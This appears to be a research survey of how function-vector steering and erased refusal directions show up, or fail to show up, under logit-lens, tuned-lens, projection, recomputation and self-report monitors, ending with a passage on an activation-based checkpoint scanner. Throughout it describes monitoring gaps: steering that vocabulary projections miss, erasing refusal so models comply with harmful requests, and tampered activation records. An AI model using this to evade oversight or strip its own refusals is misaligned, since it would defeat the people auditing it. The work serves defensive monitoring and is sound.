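Nadaf steered with function vectors, a term from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and then one word alone, a language model will usually supply the opposite. Todd and colleagues extracted a vector from such prompts and added it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, and the model then often performed the task. On GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

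Nadaf built the vectors more simply, by subtracting one average activation from another:

$$\text{FV}_{t,k,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{without}}\big], \qquad \mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\,\text{FV}_{t,k,\ell}$$

The indices $t$, $k$ and $\ell$ stand for the task, the wording of the prompt and the layer. Each average covers 15 inputs, each run once with five worked examples in front and once without, and both activations come from the last token of the prompt. Steering multiplies the difference by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to a new activation. Arditi and colleagues used the same subtraction to find refusal directions, with harmful requests in place of worked examples.

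The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Most of the tasks were to give a word's antonym, synonym, category, past tense, plural, uppercase form, first letter or reversed spelling. The others were to translate into Spanish, name a country's capital, name an object's typical colour and reverse the sentiment of a phrase. Each task had between 60 and 95 questions with known answers and eight templates for asking them, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =".

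To score steering, Nadaf gave the steered model 50 prompts without examples and let it write up to five tokens for most tasks. An answer counted as correct if the expected word appeared anywhere in them. He tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 at different layers and kept the best result. To score the lens, he ran prompts without examples and without steering, and counted how often the first token of the correct answer was among the ten highest at each layer. Either method counted as successful for a task and model if it exceeded 0.10. The 12 tasks and 6 models make 72 combinations:

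| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected the opposite kind of gap, with answers that the lens could find but steering could not bring out. Only three combinations were of that kind, all of them on Mistral. These are the ten in which steering succeeded and the lens did not:

| Task and model | Lens, unsteered | Correct answers, unsteered | Correct answers, steered |
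|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, Llama base | 0.056 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Category, Llama base | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Colour, Llama base | 0.024 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| First letter, Llama base | 0.000 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| First letter, Llama instruct | 0.047 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| First letter, Gemma instruct | 0.081 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Colour, Gemma instruct | 0.059 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Capital, Mistral instruct | 0.056 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
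| Colour, Mistral instruct | 0.071 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Synonym, Mistral instruct | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Nadaf works through the first row's case in most detail. Llama's base model named the capital for 8% of the countries without examples and 84% with five examples. Adding the function vector at layer 4 of 32 raised the figure without examples from 8% to 88%. The capital was among the lens's ten highest tokens for less than 1% of the countries in the first 20 layers and for 5.6% in the last layer.

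The steered figures are for the best of the eight templates. With the others, Llama's accuracy on capitals went as low as 0.22, and the average was 0.665. Choosing the best template also affects the count of gaps. For categories on Llama's base model, only one template gave a strong result, and the average was 0.085, below the threshold. Nadaf chose layers and strengths by their score on the test prompts, which raises the steered figures further. The large gaps remain despite these choices, since even the average for capitals is about eight times the model's unsteered accuracy.

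Nadaf also claims that steering was at least as accurate as the lens for every task on every model, but the paper's appendix contains 12 exceptions. Six are on sentiment, for which Nadaf used a different lens measure, so the two scores are hard to compare. The other six are on Mistral. For example, its base model scored 0.92 on Spanish translation when steered, while the lens scored 1.00 without steering.

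### What working vectors project to

Nadaf also projected the function vectors onto the vocabulary. On Llama's base model, the top tokens for the past-tense vector included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday", although the vector steered with accuracy above 0.90. If it worked by favouring past-tense verbs, those verbs should have ranked highest. Depending on the model, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 tokens matched any correct answer to the task. The first-letter vectors were a partial exception, since about 82% of their top tokens on Llama's base model were single characters, though not the right ones for particular words.

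Nadaf concludes that a function vector works as an instruction, such as "give the antonym", and doesn't contain an answer. This follows partly from how he made the vectors, because an average over 15 countries cannot contain the capital of another country and could at most favour capitals in general.

Todd and colleagues found that most of their vectors projected to words of the kind the task called for. The vector for capitals projected to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", the one for plurals to plural nouns, and the one for past tenses mostly to past-tense verbs. Only the vector for French translation gave nonsense. Nadaf presents his result as a replication of theirs, but the two disagree on most tasks, likely in part because they built their vectors differently. Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of a few attention heads, the separate units that make up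 a layer's attention. They chose the heads (ten in GPT-J) whose output did most to restore the right answer in prompts with scrambled examples. Nadaf's subtraction keeps everything that differs between a prompt with examples and one without, including its length and layout. The models also differed, so it's unclear from this comparison whether the method or the model matters more.

The two studies agree that the leading words in a projection don't determine what a vector does. Todd and colleagues built new vectors to match each working vector's projection on the 100 most likely tokens. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals. When they matched all of the roughly 50,000 tokens, accuracy recovered to 39.6% on antonyms but fell further on capitals, to 29.0%. This match was very close, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0019, where 0 would mean identical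 distributions. Two vectors can thus have almost the same projection and very different effects, as one would expect if later layers respond to directions that only weakly affect the unembedding's output. Some of the loss may instead come from the vector's length, which the projection doesn't capture.

An auditor who finds an unexplained vector in the software around a model can't conclude that it is harmless just because its projection onto the vocabulary is gibberish. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting and changing models, identifies the main limitation of vocabulary projection as its assumption that a vector shares the unembedding's coordinates. Projecting a vector meant for an early layer relies on this assumption most, because many layers still have to process the vector.

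Comparing such a vector with a known one isn't much better. Nadaf measured the cosine similarity between vectors from different templates for the same task and tested whether similar vectors also worked on each other's prompts. Once he accounted for the task, similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points of the variation in accuracy. Yet the vectors usually did work on other templates' prompts. On Llama's base model, average accuracy on capitals was 0.665 with the template that produced the vector and 0.632 with the others. Someone who steers with a function vector therefore does not need users to phrase requests in a particular way.

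### Trying stronger decoders

Nadaf trained a tuned lens for each layer and applied it to the gaps to test whether the middle layers merely stored the answers in different coordinates. The tuned lens still did not recover the answer in 13 of 14 cases. The exception was first letters on Llama's instruction-tuned model, where the score rose from 0.047 to 0.128, above the threshold.

The number 14 does not match the earlier count of ten gaps, and the paper doesn't explain why. Sentiment is a likely source of the difference. The discussion of the tuned lens lists sentiment as a gap for Gemma's instruction-tuned model, but the count of ten uses the separate sentiment measure, by which the lens succeeds on every model.

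The tuned lens in this study was also weaker than the one that Belrose and colleagues designed, which can rotate an activation. Nadaf's lens only multiplies each number in the activation by its own factor and adds a constant, so it could not undo the quarter turn that hid "Sorry" in the toy model. A decoder that can undo fewer distortions proves less when it fails, so the simpler lens's failure is weaker negative evidence, not stronger as Nadaf argues. Nadaf also trained the lens to reproduce the last layer's activation rather than its predictions, and on five of the six models the correction made the average reading slightly worse. The test rules out differences of scale between layers as the main explanation, but not rotations.

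Nadaf then tried a more flexible decoder, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. He trained one on the unsteered activations at every other layer, using 80% of a task's inputs, and tested whether it could predict the answers for the rest. Such a network can score well without extracting information from the activations, for instance by learning which answers are common, so he trained an identical network as a control, using the same activations but with the answers shuffled among the inputs. A task counted as decodable only if the real network ranked the right answer in its top ten for at least 10% of the test cases and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points.

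By that rule, the network closed five of the ten gaps. The clearest case was first letters on Gemma's instruction-tuned model, where it scored 0.912 against 0.346 for the control. For capitals on Llama's base model, it scored 0.396 at layer 2, against 0.125 for the control. In these cases, the activations contained information about the answer that the unembedding could not extract.

The other five gaps, which Nadaf calls invisible to every decoder he tried and the strongest form of his claim, are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them concern colours, and that task has only about eight possible colours, so a network that always lists all of them will usually have the right one in its top ten. The controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on these three, so the real network could score almost no higher. The test therefore could not detect information about colours, which may still be present.

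For synonyms on Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the network scored 0.049, but it also did badly on answers that the plain lens found easily. For past tenses on Llama's base model, the lens scored 0.678 and the network 0.056. The network probably did badly because nearly every verb has its own past tense, so most of the correct answers in the test never appeared in training. Synonyms vary in much the same way, so a failure there is little evidence of what the activations contain. The remaining case is first letters on Llama's base model, where the real network scored 0.331 and the control 0.309.

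### Reading the steered run

The lens readings in the table come from runs without steering, so they would not show that a monitor misses steering even if the lens really did miss the answer in all ten cases. A monitor would read the activations of the steered model.

The unsteered runs also contained little for the lens to show. In seven of the ten gaps, the unsteered model answered fewer than 10% of the prompts correctly. When Llama's base model doesn't name the capital, for example, there is no reason to expect the capital near the top of the lens's list. The other three gaps all concern first letters, where the scoring has its own problems.

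Nadaf took some readings after steering, which are the ones relevant to monitoring. For capitals on Llama's base model, the highest reading at any later layer and with any template was 0.078, hardly above the 0.056 without steering. The paper reports that readings barely moved for the Llama and Gemma gaps in general. On Mistral they moved a great deal, with the lens's accuracy for object colours rising from 0.012 to 0.918. On Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the largest rise at any layer was above 0.9 for seven of the eleven tasks in the appendix, including antonyms, plurals and Spanish translation. It was only 0.078 for capitals, so the difference between model families is not consistent across tasks.

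Nadaf's explanation is that the vectors work in two ways. On Mistral, they write information about the answer into the part of the residual stream that the unembedding reads. On Llama and Gemma, they alter how later layers process the text, by changing what attention picks up or which parts of the MLPs become active. The toy model's third coordinate works in this second way. Vector length does not explain the difference, since Gemma's vectors were 15 to 30 times longer than Mistral's but changed the logit lens output less.

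The published abstract of *Steerable but Not Decodable* generalizes this, claiming that vocabulary projections are "blind" to such steering on the most widely deployed model families. Another result in the paper makes that doubtful. Across the twelve tasks on Llama's base model, the largest rise in the lens reading had a correlation of 0.84 with steering accuracy, and on the instruction-tuned model the figure was 0.82. So on Llama, the lens reading tended to rise more on tasks where steering worked better. These correlations don't show how large the rises were, but they are a reason not to treat the gap cases as typical of the whole family.

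### One token against five

The last layer provides a check on the readings after steering, because the lens is exact where it performs the same calculation that produces the model's output. Nadaf had the models always write the token with the highest logit, so if steering makes Llama answer "Paris" immediately, "Paris" must be first on the lens's list at the last layer.

Steering produced the right capital for 88% of the prompts, yet the highest lens reading afterwards was 7.8%. If both figures describe the same steered runs, then in about four out of five prompts the token Nadaf looked for was not among the ten most likely next tokens. The model must have written the capital a little later or begun it with a different token. Otherwise, the readings did not include the final output or came from a different steering strength. A vector whose effect does not show up through the unembedding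 cannot explain the difference, because the unembedding also produces the model's answer.

The scoring rules are compatible with both of the first two explanations. A steered answer passed if it contained the capital anywhere in five tokens, so a model could begin with a quotation mark or "the city of" and still pass. The lens test covered only the token directly after the prompt. Tokenisers also use different tokens for a word with a space before it and the same word without one. Nadaf tried each expected answer both ways and chose one. For first letters he used the letter without a space, although a model that continues "The first letter of apple is" would normally write a space first.

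The rule for first letters is too lenient on the steering side as well. The model could write three tokens, which can easily contain a given letter by accident. Gemma's instruction-tuned model scored 0.41 on this task without examples and 0.15 with five. Examples should make such an easy task easier, so the score probably measures something other than whether the model named the letter.

How much of the gap comes from scoring depends on the comparison. In the ten-gap table, for capitals on Llama's base model, steered answers score 0.88 and the unsteered lens scores 0.056, a difference of 0.82. The model's written answers scored 0.08 without steering, so steering accounts for about 0.80 of the difference and the change of scoring method for about 0.02. For first letters on Gemma's instruction-tuned model, unsteered answers scored 0.33 more than the lens did on unsteered activations, so scoring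 accounts for about a third of that gap. In the readings after steering, which matter most for monitoring, almost all of the difference between 0.88 and 0.078 must come from scoring or from how the readings were matched to the runs.

Counting only the first token of each steered answer would remove this uncertainty, as would applying the lens at every token the steered model writes. A monitor should apply the lens at every token anyway, since even an ordinary refusal may not reach "sorry" until its third token.

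A monitor that reads every token will detect the steered words by the last layer, but an auditor could get the same information from the text. The lens is useful to an auditor only if it shows something earlier. Nadaf's steering vectors worked best a median of 12 layers, and at most 26, before the lens first showed the answer in unsteered runs. If later layers need that long to turn a steering vector into words, the lens may show nothing unusual in the layers between. Even when it does show changed words, an auditor cannot tell from the lens alone whether steering, an edit to the weights or the prompt changed them.

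### Other evidence for the gap

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have replicated Nadaf's study. Gupta cites the gap and proposes a way to separate a vector's direct and indirect effects, but leaves the experiments to a separate plan. Earlier papers also support the general observation. Todd and colleagues found that their function vectors worked best in early and middle layers and lost most of their effect in late ones. A vector that simply favoured certain words should work at least as well near the end, where fewer layers can interfere with it, so they inferred that function vectors trigger computations in later layers. Nadaf also cites two 2025 papers, by Sinii and colleagues and by Ward and colleagues, as reporting that steering vectors for early and middle layers do not project to the words they promote.

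It is uncertain how often this happens in other models. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested several steering methods, including function vectors, on models that earlier studies had not covered and found that the methods' performance varied widely. It also found that models differ in how token probabilities develop from layer to layer, which the logit lens measures. Nadaf notes that models larger than his may represent information in a form closer to the unembedding, which would narrow the gap. He tested only one way of making steering vectors and only tasks with very short answers.

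*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a model's activations can also contain readable information that has no influence on its output. An auditor who finds a readable signal for harmfulness in a suspect checkpoint should therefore not assume that the model still acts on it. To test this, the auditor has to change the signal and see whether the answer changes, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

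Nadaf advises that only behavioural evaluation is reliable for judging whether a steering vector works. His evidence supports this against vocabulary projections and cosine similarity, the two alternatives he examined most closely, but it does not cover every internal measurement. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of how far apart two sets of activations lie strongly predicted how well a vector made from them would steer, across several model families and datasets. These results are correlations, and they cover only one steering method, which, like Nadaf's, subtracts one average activation from another. But the measures don't use the unembedding, so they can still pick up a direction that projects only weakly onto the vocabulary.

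## What can be seen when refusal is switched off in a running model

Suppose a firm runs a chat model whose file is identical to the original, but the software around it erases the refusal direction during every pass. The model then answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Someone monitoring the activations with the logit lens will always see the changed answer and will sometimes see the erasure's effect on later layers. They will see the erasure itself only if the erased direction favours recognisable words.

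As of October 2026, no published study seems to have applied a logit lens or tuned lens to a model after its refusal direction was erased, either in the running software or in the weights. The evidence is indirect and comes from how the lens works and from experiments on related changes.

### The alteration, its effects and the answer

At the layer where the software acts, the activation $\mathbf{h}$ has a component $c = \hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ along the refusal direction, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is that direction scaled to length 1. Erasing the direction sets $c$ to zero, which changes the lens's logits by approximately

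$$\Delta z \approx -c\,\tilde{W}_U\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $\tilde{W}_U$ is again the unembedding combined with the effect of the final normalisation. The change depends on how large $c$ was and on which words the direction projects to. Some directions, such as the one Kazei derived to separate correct from incorrect answers, project to nothing recognisable. Even where the words are clear, the monitor needs one reading from just before the alteration and one from just after, because you can't tell from a single list of tokens that anyone has changed the vector.

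The later layers no longer receive the refusal component, so they may produce fewer refusal words. The lens can show this only from the layer where those words would have risen in the ranking. In the intact Qwen2.5 7B, that happens late for "sorry", which Howard and colleagues never found ranked first before block 22 of 28.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) comes closest to a lens reading of switched-off refusal. The study trained Qwen2.5-14B to respond to a special token in the prompt. On questions about hazardous biology, adding the token lowered the logit of "Sorry" by 5.5 and that of "Cannot" by 4.7 at layer 45 of 48. A drop of 5.5 makes "Sorry" about 245 times less likely relative to a word whose logit stays the same. The lens therefore shows this kind of switch clearly near the end of the model, but the result provides little evidence about earlier layers. The switch also works through the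 prompt and trained weights rather than through software that alters activations.

Refusal tokens can help separate unsafe prompts from safe ones as early as a model's middle layers. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) monitored three unaltered models that accept both images and text. They built a vector with a 1 for each refusal token in the vocabulary and a 0 for every other token, then computed its cosine with the lens's logits at each layer. The gap between unsafe and safe prompts tended to grow in the middle layers and shrink towards the end. They identified the first and last layers where the gap was larger than at the final layer, and scored each prompt using the layers between them. Averaged over four test sets, the AUROC was 0.922 for LLaVA, 0.903 for CogVLM and 0.826 for Qwen-VL.

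This score identifies unsafe prompts because the model's refusal is still in place. If someone erased the refusal direction, an unsafe prompt would probably score low and pass as safe. To detect removal, a monitor would have to send requests known to be harmful and look for scores well below the reference model's.

### What the lens adds to a behavioural test

If both models always write the token with the highest logit, the lens at the last layer shows only what the text shows. For a request that the intact model refuses, this is that the intact model refuses and the altered one doesn't. The two runs are identical up to the first alteration, so the lens can add information only in the layers between the point where its readings start to differ and the last layer.

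Those layers give a monitor little extra time, since the model finishes the pass in a fraction of a second and the monitor can hold back the token until it has checked it. The lens can help locate the cause, because the layer where the readings diverge gives a rough idea of where to look.

Finding that layer requires running the reference model on the same text. Once the two models' answers diverge, their inputs differ, so their activations would differ anyway. The inspector should therefore give both models the same opening words for the answer. The two answers may not diverge at the first token. Cyberey and Evans (2025) point out in *Steering the CensorShip* that an answer beginning with "I" may continue as "I'm sorry" or "I'm happy to help".

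The layer at which the readings diverge depends on the model. Nadaf found that steering changed the lens's readings a great deal on many Mistral tasks and hardly at all in the Llama and Gemma gap cases. Refusal also develops at different depths in different models. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) grouped activations by whether the model went on to refuse. The groups formed in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. The timing also depends on the intervention, because software that acts in a late layer leaves fewer layers in which the lens could show any effect before the answer.

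Nadaf's results may not carry over to refusal, because the tasks differ in ways that work in both directions:

- His steering added a vector, and the lens looked for a word that should appear. Erasing refusal takes something away, so the lens has to look for words that fail to appear, and they can be missing for many reasons.
- His tasks had one correct answer of a word or so. A model that complies with a harmful request can begin in countless ways, so no single token marks compliance.
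- Refusals reuse the same few phrases for almost any request, whereas the capital of a country changes with the question. This makes refusal easier to follow with a fixed list of words.

An unaltered model can also show no refusal words at any layer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied a tuned lens to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on questions about hazardous knowledge. When the models had to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of refusal stayed near zero at every layer, even for questions they refused in open-ended form. This may be partly due to the lens, which was trained on multiple-choice prompts to match the final output and so may have learned to predict letters. Either way, the result is another reason to read the reference model in the same format as the model being checked.

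An answer without refusal words is not necessarily harmful. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a test in which erasing parts of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced formal refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the answers deflected the request, for example by calling it dangerous without saying "I cannot", and the remaining 10% did neither. Telling these apart requires a behavioural test, because someone has to read the answers.

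### Measuring along the refusal direction

A monitor can skip the vocabulary and measure how far an activation lies along the refusal direction. Cyberey and Evans compute

$$\text{comp}_{\mathbf{v}}(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{h}_{\mathbf{x}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_0)\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $\mathbf{x}$, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the direction and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_0$ is the average activation on prompts where the model wavered between refusing and complying. A positive value points towards refusal. To choose a direction, they sampled several tokens of each answer, scored them from −1 for compliance to 1 for refusal, and favoured directions whose projections correlated with the scores.

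The similarity between a model's activations and its refusal direction can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones before the model writes any refusal words. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) measured this similarity at each layer of a Gemma and a Llama model. Harmful prompts scored markedly higher, starting in early layers.

The projection also responds directly to erasure. If the software erases exactly the direction that the monitor uses, the reading takes the same value for every prompt, which an unaltered model would hardly ever produce. If the two directions differ by an angle $\theta$, and the monitor's direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless means, then

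$$\text{remaining gap} = (1-\cos^2\theta)\times\text{original gap}$$

at the layer where the erasure happens. With a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the gap remains. With 0.46, which Kazei measured between two directions for the same refusals, 79% remains and the monitor might notice nothing. Steering that adds a fixed vector instead of erasing one shifts all prompts equally and leaves the gap at that layer unchanged. A monitor should therefore compare both the gap and the average level with those of the reference model.

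A reading near zero doesn't predict the answer. When Cyberey and Evans moved the activations on harmful prompts to their neutral point, the probability of refusal was around 0.5. (Arditi and colleagues, whose erasure made models comply with most harmful requests, measured from the origin of the coordinates and not from such a neutral point.)

Reasoning models are harder to monitor this way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four and found that erasing one direction made all of them comply with more harmful requests. However, refusal was harder to separate from general ability than in ordinary chat models. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Cyberey and Evans found another direction that suppresses reasoning on sensitive topics. A monitor that tracks only the usual refusal direction could miss changes to this other direction.

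The direction that steers a model's behaviour best may not be the best one for detecting that behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that earlier studies together suggest that trained classifiers detect behaviours best and differences of means steer best. Their experiments on deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the data also affect which method works best. A firm should therefore test a refusal monitor on known refusals, even if the direction it measures controls refusal well.

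### Recognised harm without refusal

A low refusal reading is more informative alongside a measure of whether the model recognised the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues separated refusal from recognition of harm by measuring at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template that follows it. They used chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

For each position and layer, researchers averaged the model's activations on harmful requests that it refused and, separately, on harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations on harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. The answered harmful requests mostly resembled the refused harmful ones at the end of the instruction, but resembled the answered harmless ones at the end of the template. The refused harmless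 requests showed the reverse pattern. The activations thus mainly reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template. Removing the template tokens also weakened refusal. In Llama 3, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

To test whether the difference was causal, the researchers gave the model harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and then asked whether each request could cause harm. The unsteered model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction produced answers such as "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No". This suggests that the two directions represent different things.

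Taken together, the two readings give four combinations:

| Harm reading | Refusal reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model is refusing a harmful request |
| High | Low | Someone has removed refusal, a jailbreak has worked, or safety training was weak |
| Low | High | The model is refusing a harmless request |
| Low | Low | The request is harmless, or the model has not recognised the harm |

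A high harm reading with a low refusal reading is the sign to look for, provided the model still recognizes harm after refusal is removed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. After the researchers erased a single refusal direction from the weights of an OLMo, a Qwen and a Llama model, newly trained classifiers still identified moral content with an accuracy of 1.0, the same as before. However, moral content isn't the same as harmfulness, and a score that stays at the maximum would not reveal a small loss. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its harmfulness reading.

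Erasing the refusal direction may still weaken the harmfulness reading at layers where the two directions overlap. By the same formula for the remaining gap, a cosine of 0.6 between them leaves 64% of the gap along the harmfulness direction, and a cosine of 0.9 leaves 19%. *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine varies with depth and that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so a late layer is probably the better place to look for recognised harm in that model.

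Unaltered models also produce this combination. Zhao and colleagues found it with some jailbreaks, which reduced the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal much. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary the amount of computation per token, a classifier at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. However, 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 and ended in a harmful answer. This is another reason to use only plainly worded requests that the reference model refuses.

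### Detectors trained on steering

Rather than looking for missing refusal, a monitor could look for signs of steering in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, set out when this should be possible. If normal activations vary around their expected values with covariance $\Sigma$, and someone adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ at strength $\alpha$, the best detector's ratio of signal to noise is

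$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{v}}$$

A vector stands out if it is strong or if it points in a direction along which activations normally vary little. This makes erased refusal harder to detect, because activations vary a lot along the refusal direction, depending on whether the request is harmful. After the erasure, the activations for a harmful request may look like those for a harmless one along that direction. A detector that doesn't take the request into account would have little evidence of the erasure.

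The researchers fine-tuned seven chat models to report, without a separate detector, when someone had added a vector for a concept such as "London" and to name the concept. On 121 concepts left out of training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of the additions, and Llama 3 8B reported 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm on runs with no added vector.

These detectors respond to particular directions, not to interference in general. When the researchers computed the concept vectors by other methods, Gemma 2 9B still detected at least 64% of those whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more. It detected at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3, and almost never reported random vectors in that comparison. Every test added a vector, so it's unknown whether any of the models would detect the erasure of one.

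The training also weakened the refusal it was meant to protect. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although scaling the added weights to 90% of their original strength raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. The models also became easier to steer towards wrong answers, so detecting steering did not make them more resistant to it.

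*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that needs neither this training nor a reference model. It measures how activations change from one layer to the next, assuming they change smoothly in a clean run. Steering might show up as an unusual jump. But the monitor has to be calibrated on runs that define a normal change, and if the software was already erasing refusal during those runs, the erasure would count as normal.

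### Recomputing each layer

A more direct check follows from the way a transformer is built. It is reasoning from the architecture, and nobody appears to have published a test of it against erased refusal. Each layer's output depends only on its weights and the activations that enter it. Someone who has recorded those activations can run the layer again and compare the result with what the next layer actually received:

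$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} - F^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $F^{(l)}$ is the whole computation of layer $l$, including attention to earlier positions. If nothing has interfered, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is zero apart from rounding. In the toy model, steering changed (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 3) between two layers. The logit lens showed no difference, but the recomputation gives $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ = (0, 0, 3), which is the steering vector. The check works without a refusal direction, word list or harmful prompts. It requires the activations at every earlier position, because software could steer the model only while it reads the start of a conversation.

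Rounding is the main practical difficulty, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Related work suggests that this is manageable. *DiFR* (2025) compares compressed activations with those from a trusted reference run. It detected 4-bit rounding of a model's weights from two output tokens, with an AUROC above 0.999. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores 258 bytes of evidence for every 32 tokens and reports detecting changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision with no errors. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), however, TOPLOC misses changes that leave the final activations almost intact, such as noise in early layers. Removing refusal would change the final activations on a request that the model should refuse, but perhaps not much on a harmless one. Recomputing every layer would avoid this dependence on the request, but would take roughly as much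 computation as running the model again.

The check works only if the person doing it controls the software that runs the model. Software that alters activations can also alter the records of them, so a customer who receives recorded activations from an API provider has to trust that the records are accurate. A firm that runs the model itself could read the code instead, but recomputation could reveal an alteration in a library that nobody had read. Recomputation cannot reveal abliteration if it uses the suspect checkpoint's own weights, because the recomputed layer includes the same edit.

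### Asking the model

The simplest monitor would be to ask the model whether anyone has interfered with it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested something close to this on open-weight models. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations, told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". At the best settings, Gemma 3 27B answered yes for 38.2% of injections on average across 500 concepts, and it never answered yes without an injection.

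Erasing the model's refusal direction made such reports much more common. With weaker injections, the share that Gemma detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share for which it also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this suppresses accurate reports too. When they trained models to affirm having internal states, detection generally rose while false alarms stayed near zero, which supports their explanation.

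They repeated the erasure on Ministral 8B, Yi 1.5 9B, Qwen2.5 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate improved in all five models, including Gemma, and the largest gain at any combination of layer and strength ranged from 14.6 percentage points for OLMo to 58.2 for Gemma. At the weaker setting used for Gemma, the average gain for OLMo was negligible. The comparison used the logits of "Yes" and "No" instead of written answers. Each setting had only ten runs without an injection, so a single false alarm changes the result by 10 points.

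A "yes" may not mean that the model detected the injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that apparent detection, with up to 97.3% accuracy, was entirely due to injections making "yes" more likely relative to "no" in general. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues against this explanation for its own results, partly because adding a vector and adding its opposite sometimes both led to detection, whereas a simple push towards "yes" could work in only one direction.

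The logit lens can also show a signal that a model's written denial hides. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it read the first part of a conversation, then stopped injecting and asked the model about it. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. In the lens, the difference between the two cases appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked around layers 58 to 62 and shrank sharply in the last two or three. The lens usually adds little to the text, but it did here because later layers suppressed what earlier ones had made likely.

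In the same study, the written reports varied widely with the prompt. When the prompt included a document on how a model might detect injections, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%. But the most accurate of the 24 prompts, at 84%, combined a vague question with meaningless filler text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Self-report is therefore not a usable way to monitor for switched-off refusal. All of these experiments asked models about an added concept, and none asked whether refusal was missing. The higher detection rate after erasure could in principle serve as a test, in which an auditor injects known concepts and checks whether the suspect model reports them more often than the reference model does. But that takes many runs and access to the activations, and training a model to affirm internal states can also raise the detection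 rate. Sending the model a few harmful requests takes less work and tests refusal directly.

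## Checking a checkpoint by its activations

Before anyone uses an unknown checkpoint, the hosting platform or firm that receives it can run it on harmful and harmless prompts of its own, record the activations and measure the distance between the two sets. If removing refusal shrinks that distance, a short distance is a warning sign that refusal may have been removed.

The Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) is an open-source tool built on this idea. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026), written by the tool's developer at Google Cloud, reports that a scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, while a full run of the HarmBench behavioural test takes 30 to 60 minutes. AMS saves time because the model writes no answers and nobody has to judge them. It does feed the model 96 prompts, although Google's announcement,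 *Introducing AMS* (2026), advertises a verdict "without sending a single prompt".

### From 16 pairs to a score

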